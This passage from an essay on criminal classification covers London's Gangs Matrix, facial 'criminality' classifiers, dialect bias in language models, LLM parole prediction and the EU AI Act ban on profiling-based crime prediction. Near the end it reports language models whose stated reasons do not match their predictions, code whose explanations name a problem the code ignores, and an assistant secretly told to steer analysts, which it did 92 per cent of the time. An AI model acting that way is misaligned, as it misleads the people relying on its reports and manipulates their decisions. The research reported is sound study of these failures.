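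Police practice also varied between boroughs. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) shows that Hounslow, in west London, had an average of 105 people on the list in 2015 and only 5 in 2019. Yet the borough recorded 587 serious youth violence offences in the year to September 2019, slightly more than the London average. Another borough more than doubled its list in a month, adding 71 people because of gang tensions. MOPAC found that boroughs with more violence generally listed more people. But Hounslow can hardly have lost 95 per cent of its gang members in four years, so much of that fall must reflect how officers used the list.

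### Where the label went

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued an enforcement notice in November 2018. The ICO accepted that fighting gang violence was a valid purpose but found that the Met had broken data protection law. The ICO's later summary, *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix*, says the Met had not properly distinguished victims from offenders and had shared the data more widely than necessary. According to IT Pro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*, the Met had never assessed the database's effect on privacy and had not encrypted the data.

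Amnesty found that the label had reached housing associations, schools, job centres and the Home Office, which handles immigration. One family received a letter threatening eviction unless their son left his gang, but he had been dead for more than a year. Amnesty also reported that a young man lost his college place after the college learned he was on the Matrix. Police intelligence about gangs could also become evidence in deportation cases against people without British citizenship. These examples show how severe the consequences could be, but nobody counted how many listed people lost a home or a college place.

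The sharing may also have put people in danger. In January 2017 an employee of Newham council, in east London, emailed an unredacted list of 203 people to 44 recipients. Later that year members of rival gangs obtained photographs of the list through Snapchat. Several serious gang attacks followed in Newham, and some of the victims were on the list. The ICO could not establish that the leak had caused the attacks, but it fined the council £145,000.

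Some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had been removed from the Matrix and no longer qualified for it. The enforcement notice ordered the Met to erase these lists. The former convicts Foucault describes had to carry a passport that mentioned their sentence. A young man in London carried no such document, but an official could still find out that he had been a gang nominal, even if he did not know it himself.

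In Pasco County, Florida, information went in the other direction, from schools and child-welfare services to the police. The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office had combined these records with its own to list about 420 schoolchildren who might "fall into a life of crime". Low grades, poor attendance or a history of abuse could all count against a child. Nobody had to accuse the child of anything, whereas London's officers had to claim that a person was already in a gang. The sheriff's office did not tell the parents, but said the list helped officers to offer support. Under a separate programme, deputies visited "prolific offenders" and fined some families for faults such as long grass. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit over that programme and admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.

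### Whether the label changed people

The damage described so far came from how others treated people on the list. For Hacking's looping effect to occur, the listed people would also have to change, and then the category itself. The Met did not routinely tell people they were on the Matrix, and in 2021 only 19 per cent of adult Londoners had heard of it. Someone whom officers kept stopping might still guess that they were on it.

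The best interviews with people on the list are in *Being Matrixed* (2018), which the criminologist Patrick Williams wrote for StopWatch. Russell Webster, summarising it on his website, reports that police repeatedly stopped and searched these people, apparently without legal grounds, and that they felt powerless despite knowing their rights. Some people who face constant searches lose their temper, and officers then arrest them for a public order offence. If this happened often, the list would have helped to produce offences by the people on it. But the interviews cannot show how these people would have behaved if they had not been listed.

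Criminologists have measured similar effects in the United States. Akiva Liberman, David Kirk and Kideuk Kim, in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests* (2014), compared 43 young people in Chicago after their first arrest with 126 who had similar backgrounds and behaviour but no arrest. The arrested group later reported committing more offences. Their chance of another arrest rose much more, and their extra offending explained little of that rise, so most of it came from how the authorities treated them. The sample was small, and matching cannot remove every difference between the groups.

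Juan Del Toro and colleagues followed 645 Black and Latino boys in *The Criminogenic and Psychological Effects of Police Stops on Adolescent Black and Latino Boys* (2019). Boys the police had stopped reported more lawbreaking six months later, partly because the stops had distressed them. Earlier lawbreaking did not predict later stops, which makes it less likely that the police were stopping boys whose lawbreaking was already increasing.

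The largest measured effect concerns criminal convictions. In *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (2021), the economists Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel studied first-time felony defendants in Harris County, Texas, who could avoid a conviction by completing probation. Court practice changed suddenly, so some defendants got this chance while similar defendants at other times did not. Over ten years, the chance to avoid a conviction halved reoffending and raised employment by nearly half. Employers can look up convictions, so the effect may come more from lost jobs than from a change in how people see themselves.

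Some evidence suggests that labelling people can reduce violence if the police also warn them and offer help. *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (2018), by Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan, reviewed 24 evaluations of such programmes. Crime fell moderately on average, but none of the evaluations assigned people or places at random, and the better-designed ones found smaller effects.

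The London mayor's 2018 review of more than 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix found that they offended less, and became victims less often, after the police listed them. Their offending stayed lower after they came off the list. If the label had driven most of them further into crime, their offending should have risen.

However, the Mayor of London announced these findings without giving the size of the reductions or a comparison with similar people who were never listed. Officers tend to list someone after a burst of violence, and many people would become less violent after such a burst even if they weren't listed. By 2018, more than a third of those on the list were in custody, where they couldn't commit most street crime. Many of the others were in their early twenties, when young men often begin to offend less. Because of these ordinary declines, offending could have fallen even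 if the Matrix did some harm, so the reductions don't establish whether it helped.

Researchers could learn more by comparing young men with similar records in Hounslow and in a borough that kept its list long, measuring offending through surveys or hospital data as well as arrests. If the label changed the men's conduct, offending should differ between the two groups. If it changed only how police treated them, police stops should differ but offending should not.

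There is good evidence that being listed changed how officials treated people. The American studies make it plausible that some of this treatment led to more crime. Nobody has shown that listed Londoners came to see themselves as gang members because of the Matrix, or that their behaviour led the police to change their definition of a gang nominal. The pressure on that definition came mainly from campaigners, the regulator and the courts.

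### A constructed category and a real danger

Police officers wrote the definition of a gang nominal, applied it unevenly and sometimes relied on weak evidence, but this doesn't show that the people on the list were harmless. Doctors chose the blood pressure that counts as hypertension and have since changed it, yet people with high readings still have more strokes. To find out whether people in a category are more dangerous, a researcher has to compare what happens to them with what happens to similar people outside it.

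Gang violence in London was a real danger. The police recorded 95 shootings in 2021 in which a victim was hit, and linked 81 per cent of them to gangs. They also linked 31 per cent of homicides to gangs, excluding domestic abuse and terrorism. In the mayor's 2018 figures, 57 per cent of gang-related stabbings caused serious or fatal injury, compared with 34 per cent of other stabbings. The police recorded 78 gang-linked threats to life in 2021. The youngest person threatened was 15, and about three-quarters of those threatened were Black men or boys. A police force that ignored gang violence would therefore have failed many of the young people whom the Matrix also stigmatised.

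These figures also depend on police judgement, because officers decide whether an incident is gang-related. The share of shootings with an injured victim that they linked to gangs rose from 56 per cent to 81 per cent in two years. MOPAC notes that detectives put more effort into the most serious cases and so are more likely to find a gang connection in those cases. But the deaths and gunshot injuries themselves do not depend on how officers classify them.

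The Met argued that the list also protected people. *Gang matrix review scheduled for end of year, assembly hears* (Shine, 2018) reports that a senior officer defended the list to the London Assembly. In a statement quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice*, the Met said the Matrix had kept many gang members from committing serious violence or becoming its victims. That is plausible, since people in violent feuds are often both perpetrators and victims. An officer who knows that someone's friend has just been stabbed may be able to warn the likely next target.

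But the Matrix was poorly designed for finding victims. In MOPAC's model, after accounting for their own offending and other factors, people who had suffered the most serious violence were 5.7 times less likely to be listed than others, and robbery victims were 8.3 times less likely. In Chicago, by contrast, being shot raised a person's score. London's officers seem to have looked mainly for offenders, and the ICO found that they did not always mark which listed people were victims.

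The red and amber bands may have identified dangerous people quite well. The obvious test is how often people in each band went on to commit serious violence, but no published figures show this. The case for the green band is much weaker. When the Met re-examined 1,338 green entries from March 2019, it removed 488. The Mayor of London's *Mayor steps up overhaul of Met's Gang Violence Matrix* (2021) reported that over 1,000 young Black people had come off the list, and that the police had little or nothing to connect them with gangs. The same category could therefore track real danger in one part of the list and mislabel hundreds of people in another.

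A list of proven gunmen would also not need the word "gang". If two men have the same record of robbery and group violence, the gang label is useful only if it improves the prediction. The Met never published evidence that it did. The label had a drawback either way, because a housing officer who heard it did not learn whether the man's risk rating was red or green.

### The settlement and what came next

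In 2022 the human rights organisation Liberty took the Met to court on behalf of Awate Suleiman, a musician, and UNJUST, a group that campaigns against discrimination in policing. Suleiman had spent about two years trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix. The Met settled in November 2022, before a full hearing. It accepted that it had operated the Matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private and family life, and that Black people were disproportionately represented on it. It also agreed to remove more than 1,000 people it considered low risk, and its commissioner, Mark Rowley, promised a complete redesign.

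The Met abandoned the Matrix in early 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by their recorded involvement in violence, whether or not they belong to a gang. This removes the loosest part of the old definition, so an officer can no longer list someone for appearing in a music video with suspected gang members. But the ranking still depends on police records, so any inequality in whom officers suspect of violence can carry over into the new list.

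## Experiments that inferred criminality from faces and dialect

The lists and scores described so far began with files that police, prisons or other agencies kept on people. Some researchers have tried to use computers to pick out criminals from much less, such as a photograph of a face or a few lines of writing. These were experiments, and no court acted on the results. They matter to the Foucauldian argument because they raise the question of where the idea of a criminal comes from when no official supplies it.

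### The criminal type before computers

In the 1870s the Italian doctor Cesare Lombroso claimed that born criminals could be identified by their physical features. *Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the university course Calling Bullshit, lists the jaw, forehead, eyes and ears among the features he thought revealing. His theory had no sound scientific basis, and criminologists dropped it in the first half of the twentieth century.

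The English scientist Francis Galton used photography to look for a criminal type. In the late 1870s he obtained prison photographs of convicts, grouped them by crime, and exposed several faces onto a single plate, so that only the features they shared stayed sharp. The blended faces looked more respectable than the individual ones.

Alphonse Bertillon, who worked for the Paris police, had the more practical aim of identifying former convicts, who often gave false names. In the 1880s he began recording each man's body measurements, description and standard photographs on a card, and filed the cards by measurement. An officer could then measure a suspect and look up whether the police already knew him.

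The American photographer and critic Allan Sekula compared Bertillon and Galton in "The Body and the Archive" (1986), an essay that draws on Foucault. Each of Bertillon's cards identified one person and did not depend on any theory of what criminals look like, whereas Galton tried to combine a whole file of photographs into a picture of a type. Sekula also argued that nineteenth-century studio portraits honoured respectable people while police photographs helped to control suspect ones, and that viewers understood each kind partly by contrast with the other.

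### Sorting men by their ID photographs

Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, defended an experiment that nearly repeated Galton's. The two engineers had collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They took 1,126 of them from the internet and counted these men as non-criminals, and they counted the other 730 as criminals. Police had published 330 of the 730 photographs in wanted notices, and a city police department supplied the rest under a confidentiality agreement. The paper describes the men in the criminal group as convicted, although almost half of their photographs came from wanted notices.

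Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and evened out the lighting. They then used the pictures to train four kinds of classifier, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new ones. They trained each one on nine-tenths of the photographs and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every photograph had been tested. The best classifier, a neural network, was right 89.5 per cent of the time. Someone who called every man in the collection a non-criminal would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

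Wu and Zhang checked whether the classifiers were just memorising pictures by retraining them on the same photographs with random labels. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. They also added visual noise to hide any traces of particular cameras, and the neural network still got 77 per cent right. These tests show that the two sets of photographs differed, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime.

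Calling Bullshit offers a simpler explanation, which is that the non-criminals may have been smiling slightly. Their pictures came from websites, and the men or their employers had presumably chosen flattering ones, while nobody had chosen the criminals' ID photographs for that reason. Wu and Zhang reported that the criminals' upper lips were 23 per cent more curved on average, and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20 per cent smaller. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, which would account for both differences. It does not account for the third difference, a shorter distance between the criminals' eyes, but that was only about 6 per cent.

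The critics also raised an objection that would hold even if every man had worn the same expression. Some research suggests that juries convict unattractive defendants more readily. If Chinese courts do something similar, a classifier trained on convicts' faces could learn which facial features make a man more likely to be convicted.

In their reply, Wu and Zhang said they had controlled for smiles, though not for fainter expressions. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal faces, only a more relaxed look. Wu and Zhang thought the disagreement might be cultural. But a relaxed look also depends on the occasion, and a man sitting for his company's website has more reason to relax. Wu and Zhang conceded that they had been unable to control for social class and that doing so would probably lower the accuracy. They also called it a "serious oversight" to have treated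 convictions as the truth about who was a criminal.

The reply also includes a calculation to show that the classifier would be useless in practice. It takes China's crime rate as 0.36 per cent and assumes that the classifier flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of everyone else. Of 10,000 men, 36 would be criminals, and the classifier would flag 32 of them along with about 700 other men. A flagged man would therefore have only a 4.4 per cent chance of being a criminal. This is the problem of rare outcomes again, and it is a good argument against using the classifier, but it does not defend the original paper's claim that the results established the "validity" of inferring criminality from faces.

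Wu and Zhang said afterwards that they had only wanted to find out whether a machine could learn people's first impressions of a face. But they had trained their classifiers on police records, not on anyone's impressions. They did report that 50 students judged a set of computer-blended faces much as the classifier would have. The students and the classifier may simply have responded to the same expressions, much as Laune's prisoners and the Illinois sociologists had shared an idea of what a bad risk looked like.

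When Wu and Zhang averaged the criminal faces and the noncriminal faces, the two averages were almost indistinguishable, much as Galton's composite portraits of criminals had come out looking ordinary. Sekula's distinction between two uses of photography also fits their data well. The noncriminals' portraits were made to present men at their best, while the criminals' pictures had been collected by the police, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two kinds of photograph apart. A fair test would use pictures from a single official register, taken before any of the men had a criminal record, and then track who acquired one.

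### Verdicts based on dialect

Chatbots can now judge faces without a specially collected set of photographs. *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which popular systems relied on arbitrary features to judge how trustworthy people were and whether they were likely to commit crimes. Researchers have studied this kind of judgement more closely in written text.

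*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models associate African American English with crime. These models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in a vast amount of text, and so pick up which words tend to go together, including words about people. African American English has its own grammar, such as an unchanging "be" for something that happens regularly. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American English and in Standardised American English, without mentioning race, and asked for predictions about the writers. In the stricter version, each pair of tweets had the same meaning, so the models could base their predictions only on the dialect.

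"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (2024) tested 12 language models released between 2019 and 2023, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the models chose whether to convict or acquit a person accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text the person had written. They convicted in about 69 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62 per cent when it was in Standard American English. In another experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life in prison and death. They chose death in about 28 per cent of cases for African American English and 23 per cent for Standard American English.

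The rates themselves mean little, because no court would try someone on the basis of a tweet. The difference between dialects matters because the texts contained nothing about guilt, but it was modest. In the murder experiment, the models usually gave the same kind of answer for both dialects, though they sentenced speakers of African American English to death roughly a fifth more often.

The researchers also prompted the models for adjectives to describe the writers. Psychologists at Princeton had asked students to choose adjectives for African Americans in 1933 and in later decades. The models' adjectives for writers of the dialect most closely matched the 1933 answers, and included "lazy", "stupid" and "aggressive". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the adjectives were much more positive. Developers had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further using people's ratings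 of their answers, which changed how the models described African Americans but not how they described writers of the dialect. Both models gave only positive adjectives for the named group and only negative ones for the dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and deliberately garbled sentences, and found that a general bias against informal or misspelled text could not account for the models' results. The associations also grew stronger when a text contained more features of African American English. People make similar judgements. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, listeners thought a Black speaker giving an alibi sounded more criminal when he used the dialect.

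### Tests on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found the same stereotypes in later models. It tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated. All 19 also rated the texts as angrier, but this difference was much smaller and was statistically significant in only nine models. The bias therefore seems strongest in judgements of education and weaker in judgements of traits closer to the old criminal type.

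*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a closer match to that type. Models from ten institutional and national settings associated the dialect with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", which the paper links to the way American media and courts have treated Black people as criminals. A second Black variety of English had different associations, so the models were not simply penalizing all non-standard English. The researchers measured probabilities inside the models, not decisions about people.

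In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The gap between the dialects grew when a model saw both tweets together, as it might when ranking job applicants. Telling the model which dialect it was reading increased the bias further. The 2024 finding that models judge people more favorably when a prompt is explicit involved naming a race rather than a dialect, and developers may have trained their models to be careful only about race. The researchers also retrained one of the models to give both tweets in a pair the same score. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it saw two.

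The stereotype may come partly from what developers leave out of the training text. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters remove so much African American English that it makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in major collections. If so, models may learn about the dialect's speakers largely from what other people write about them. Nobody has shown that this produces the stereotype, but researchers could test it by training small models on collections that differ only in how much of the dialect they contain.

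These later studies measured ratings and associations, not verdicts. Their results make it likely that newer models would also treat defendants differently by dialect, but the figures for convictions and death sentences still come from tests of earlier models.

### Predicting rearrest from parole hearings

The dialect experiments gave the models nothing useful to judge by. In *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026), Hannah Laqueur, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, and Ryan Copus, a law professor at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, gave seven language models much more information by having them read transcripts of 113 parole hearings and estimate each prisoner's risk of rearrest. They compared the estimates with those of a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases using 91 facts from official records. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than the conventional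 model, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for the task.

GPT-5 beat the statistical rule, which runs against a long line of research. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in the 1950s that statistical rules predict behaviour better than experts do. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a century of evidence for Meehl's view, beginning with the parole studies of the 1920s. GPT-5 worked more like one of Meehl's experts, since it read a whole case and drew on general knowledge.

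GPT-5's advantage could come from better reasoning or from better information, since it had the transcripts while the conventional model had only the recorded facts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) suggests that the information made the difference. In that study, a language model predicted reoffending from the usual table of facts about each defendant, and its predictions explained nothing that the facts had not already explained. A prisoner's own account at a hearing may contain relevant details that are missing from such tables.

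The sample is also small. If 30 of the 113 people had been rearrested and a tool had an AUC of 0.70, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.12. Comparing two tools on the same people is more precise, but a small difference between them could still be due to chance. Like Burgess's table, such a test can cover only people the board released.

Other results are less favourable to language models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a study by Mallari and colleagues, who found that language models were generally worse at predicting reoffending than traditional models and people. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), a pilot study using invented cases, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave higher risk scores than human assessors and relied more on fixed facts about a person's past. Laune had criticised Burgess's factors for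 relying on such facts.

Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. This unreliability may matter more to a parole board than a small gain in accuracy. A language model can, in seconds, write the kind of life story about each prisoner that Foucault's psychiatrists gave the courts, and the board could copy it into its decision as the official reason. Even if the prisoner then disproved every statement in it, the prediction might not change, because it was based on something else.

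The prediction could also depend on how the prisoner talks, since a transcript records a person's dialect along with the answers. Researchers could check by rewriting the prisoner's words in another dialect, keeping the meaning, and asking for a new prediction. If the scores changed, a more accurate tool would also penalise people for their speech.

### Whether the machine supplies the category

De Laat defends the idea that prediction is a form of discipline, and writes that machine learning "does not create suspect categories". He reasons that an institution has already set the norm and supplied it as the target variable, so the algorithm may pick out new suspects but not a new kind of suspect.

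The face study fits this description. Police and courts had already decided who the criminals were, and the classifiers only learned to match faces to those labels. The serious oversight that Wu and Zhang admitted was also a mistake about a label they had accepted from someone else. However, if the critics are right, the classifiers learned to recognise a kind of photograph, so the institution supplied the category's name but not its content. Wu and Zhang also had a computer group the criminal faces by similarity, without labels, and it produced four "subtypes" of criminal face that no police force had requested. De Laat allows for this by limiting his claim to "at least supervised learning", or learning from labelled examples.

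Language models are harder to fit into de Laat's account. He was writing about tools that banks, airports and police forces build for a purpose, and nobody builds a general language model to find criminals. Its training text isn't labelled to show who was guilty. In the dialect experiments, the researchers supplied the choice between convicting and acquitting, so that part came from outside the model, as he would expect. But the prompts gave no reason to connect a dialect with guilt, and that connection came from the models' training.

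De Laat could answer that the models still created nothing, since listeners judged the alibi in the same way and the adjectives go back to at least 1933. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the machine invented the stereotype. But the other half of his claim fails, because no institution chose the category or supplied it as a target. This makes the association harder to find and remove. Anyone could read in the Pontiac parole table that a man lost a mark for being Black, and an official could have crossed the line out. A language model has no such line, and Hofmann and colleagues found the association only by comparing thousands of answers, after the developers' own attempts at correction had mostly hidden it.

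Some Foucauldians would see this as power/knowledge on a larger scale. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that a model's training text carries the authority of the institutions that wrote and published most of it, and that the model's answers reproduce that authority. This is plausible for criminality, since police statements, court reports and crime news must make up much of what people have written about it. But the argument goes further than Foucault's best evidence, which concerned institutions that gathered knowledge about the people they governed. Stereotypes can also spread through jokes, novels and online arguments. To show that official writing is responsible, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without it, and see whether the link between dialect and guilt is weaker in the models trained without it.

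The rearrest study falls between the two cases. Laqueur and Copus chose the outcome, rearrest, which is an official category, but they left GPT-5 to determine what a person likely to be rearrested sounds like. An agency that used GPT-5 this way would choose what to predict, while the model would supply the picture of the delinquent behind the prediction.

Agencies may also stop choosing what a prediction tool estimates, because many analysts now ask language models to write the code. Zhang and Coston tested this practice. One of their examples was a hotline for reports of child abuse, where staff want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. This cannot be read directly from the records, because many of the children were investigated and helped, which may have kept them safe. A tool trained on all the records will therefore rate some children as low risk because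 help worked for children like them. One remedy, under certain assumptions, is to train only on cases that nobody investigated.

The researchers gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of the problem and some sample data. The table shows how often the code dealt with the difficulty without a hint in the prompt.

| Setting | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
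| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% |

With full instructions, the figure rose to between 99 and 100 per cent. Without them, 57 per cent of the newer models' answers on child welfare mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not account for it in the code. The study did not cover parole or bail, but the same problem arises there because supervision or detention affects who is rearrested.

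De Laat's institution could still correct such a mistake if someone there noticed it. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which expert analysts worked with an AI assistant secretly instructed to favour one randomly chosen outcome measure. The analysts chose that measure in 92 per cent of cases.

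## The European ban on predicting crime from personal profiles

Agencies usually decide what their tools predict, but a legislature can forbid some predictions. The European Union did so in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which bans certain predictions that a person will commit a crime. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It relies on a distinction close to Foucault's, between judging people for what they have done and judging them for what they are like.

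### What the article covers

The article applies to anyone who markets, puts into service or uses an AI system for this purpose, so a software company and a police force can both break it. Burgess's table, which a clerk could add up by hand, would not count as an AI system. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the ban took effect, explain the other conditions. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are non-binding. A court could therefore read the article differently.

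The ban applies only to systems that assess or predict the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence. It does not cover predictions about companies or administrative offences such as petty traffic violations. It also does not cover predictions about places, so police in the EU can still use software like PredPol. But if they add a neighbourhood's score to the profile of someone who lives there, the Commission treats the result as a prediction about a person.

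For the ban to apply, the prediction must also rest "solely" on profiling the person or on assessing their "personality traits and characteristics". Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. The Commission includes systems that apply a profile drawn from past offenders to someone new, as actuarial tools do. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of "personality traits and characteristics".

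The scope of the ban therefore depends on the word "solely". The Commission says that any further elements have to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a police force could not escape the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The article itself always allows one use, which is to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity when that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to a criminal activity. An officer who merely looks over a score before acting on it does not meet this condition, because the assessment has to be based on such facts before the system is used to support it.

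The Commission gives the example of two people whom the police suspect of planning an armed robbery because of their messages in dark-web chat groups about buying weapons. The police may lawfully use software that combines crime forecasts for places with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. The ban covers a system that predicts terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status. The Commission thinks it is also likely to cover a tool that rates children's risk of "future violent and property offending" partly by the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends.

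### A personality score and a conviction score

The ban would apply if a police force gave residents with no criminal record a questionnaire like the COMPAS Criminal Personality scale, then used an AI system to estimate each person's risk of committing a violent crime from the answers. The predictions would rest only on the residents' traits, with no facts linking any of them to a crime.

Suppose a prison service uses software to score the risk that a man serving a sentence for robbery will commit another crime. The software uses the number of his convictions, his age at the first one and the number of violent incidents he has had in prison. This is also profiling, because a computer evaluates him by comparing him with earlier prisoners. But the prison may use the score because a court has convicted him, and the Commission treats a conviction as a verifiable fact linking a person to criminal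 activity.

The two examples become harder to separate if the prison also gives the robber the personality questionnaire. The Commission's examples of permitted systems include one that helps decide on early release. It may include an assessment of the prisoner's personality, provided this only supports a human assessment of past offences and of behaviour relevant to rehabilitation. The law could therefore allow the same thirteen statements to be used as evidence about a prisoner but not about a resident.

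The Commission reads the exception a little more broadly than its wording suggests. The exception refers to a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, which most naturally means a crime under investigation. At a parole hearing, the prisoner has already been convicted of a crime such as robbery, and the prediction concerns a different crime that may never happen. The Commission lets the earlier crime justify that prediction, and applies the same reasoning to people awaiting trial, whom the law presumes innocent. On its reading, a judge may consult a tool trained on age group, income and employment as well as criminal history, as long as the decision has other valid grounds.

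### Tools the Act calls high-risk

The Act puts most tools that predict reoffending in a second category, "high-risk", and allows them under conditions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives law-enforcement examples, including tools that police use on detained young suspects, and tools that help probation officers, prisons and criminal courts estimate reoffending. Software that estimates who will become a victim of crime is also high-risk. That would include the first version of Chicago's list, at least until the police began treating the likely victims as suspects. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen are not high-risk if they are not linked to identifiable people.

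An agency that uses a high-risk tool must assign trained people to oversee it, with the authority to override or stop it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The Act already bans the personality score for residents, but its high-risk duties will not apply to the score for prisoners until then, although data protection and criminal procedure law still apply. About a year after the ban began, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

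### Britain's research on predicting homicide

Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent ban. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study then called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry told Statewatch it wanted to "review offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide", as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes an agreement under which Greater Manchester Police shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The ministry expected "health markers", covering mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, to predict well. The documents also mentioned "future operationalisation".

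The ministry published its results in December 2025. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) covers 274,811 people who had at least one conviction before 2015. Because homicide is rare, the researchers predicted a wider outcome, a conviction within the next nine years for an offence that caused death or serious harm. In that time, 4.5 per cent of the men and 1.9 per cent of the women had such a conviction.

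The preferred model used 40 facts about each person. In the data used to build it, 20 per cent of the men it flagged were later convicted of serious violence. The published figures imply that, for every 10,000 men, it flagged about 370, of whom about 73 were later convicted, and missed about 377 others who were convicted. The success rate fell to 18 per cent for men whose records were not used to build the model. For women, the report gives a success rate of about 1 in 15, but the rate on records not used to build the model was 4.5 per cent, or about 1 in 22. That is still better than chance, but Setchi and colleagues say nobody can predict such offences with high certainty.

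Some of Statewatch's fears did not come true in the published study. Psychiatric problems predicted little, though the data on them were poor and often self-reported. Records from two police forces, which covered about 8 per cent of the sample, did not improve the ministry's predictions. For men, the most precise indicator was recorded violence in custody. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

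The ministry says that this was research and not an operational tool. But its latest published account of the project, the December 2025 report, advises the prison and probation service to add prison incidents to the predictors it already uses, and encourages police forces to build their own for people with convictions. It also suggests that such work could support research on similar models for people without convictions. An EU country could probably adopt the ministry's model as a high-risk system, because everyone in it has a conviction. A police model that scored people without convictions on health and personal circumstances would probably be illegal there.

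### Acts, character and the criminal record

Article 5(1)(d) protects people without a record from officials who look for signs of criminality in their life history. It gives much less protection after a conviction, when officials may again consider the person's upbringing, work and temperament along with the act. The law therefore limits who can become a delinquent in Foucault's sense but keeps the category.

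A criminal record is also partly a record of what institutions did. In the British study, two of the strongest predictors for both men and women were age at first sanction and the rate of offending over a person's criminal career. If the police formally caution one 13-year-old boy and send another home with a telling-off for the same theft, only the first acquires an early sanction. Records of prison incidents also depend on staff, since an officer decides whether to write up a scuffle. The recommendation to include conduct in prison in the score resembles the ideas of French prison reformers in the 1830s.

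The law has good reasons to treat a conviction differently from a birthplace. Prosecutors had to prove the offence or obtain a guilty plea, and the defendant could answer the charge and appeal. He could also usually have avoided committing the offence, but he could not choose where he was born. These reasons are weaker for a caution, which has had less scrutiny than a conviction, and weaker still for an arrest. Anyone can verify that the police arrested a man, but this does not establish that he did anything. If courts accept arrests alone as "objective and verifiable facts", a police force could create lawful grounds for profiling someone by arresting him.

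### Whether Foucault can say that one classification is worse

This defence of convictions appeals to fairness and responsibility, but several philosophers have argued that Foucault's account gives him no basis for using these ideas. If all knowledge about people is tied to power, so is a court's finding of guilt, and it is unclear why anyone should prefer that finding to a personality score.

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981) that Foucault described modern discipline brilliantly but set aside the question of which kinds of power are legitimate. She thought he still meant his readers to feel that people should resist discipline, but never explained why resisting was better than submitting. Jürgen Habermas, in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), called this position "cryptonormative" because Foucault claimed only to describe while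 relying on hidden values. Charles Taylor argued in *Foucault on Freedom and Truth* (1984) that the idea of power makes no sense on its own. Anyone who says that a prison imposes something on its inmates has to think that they want or need something else and would be freer without the imposition.

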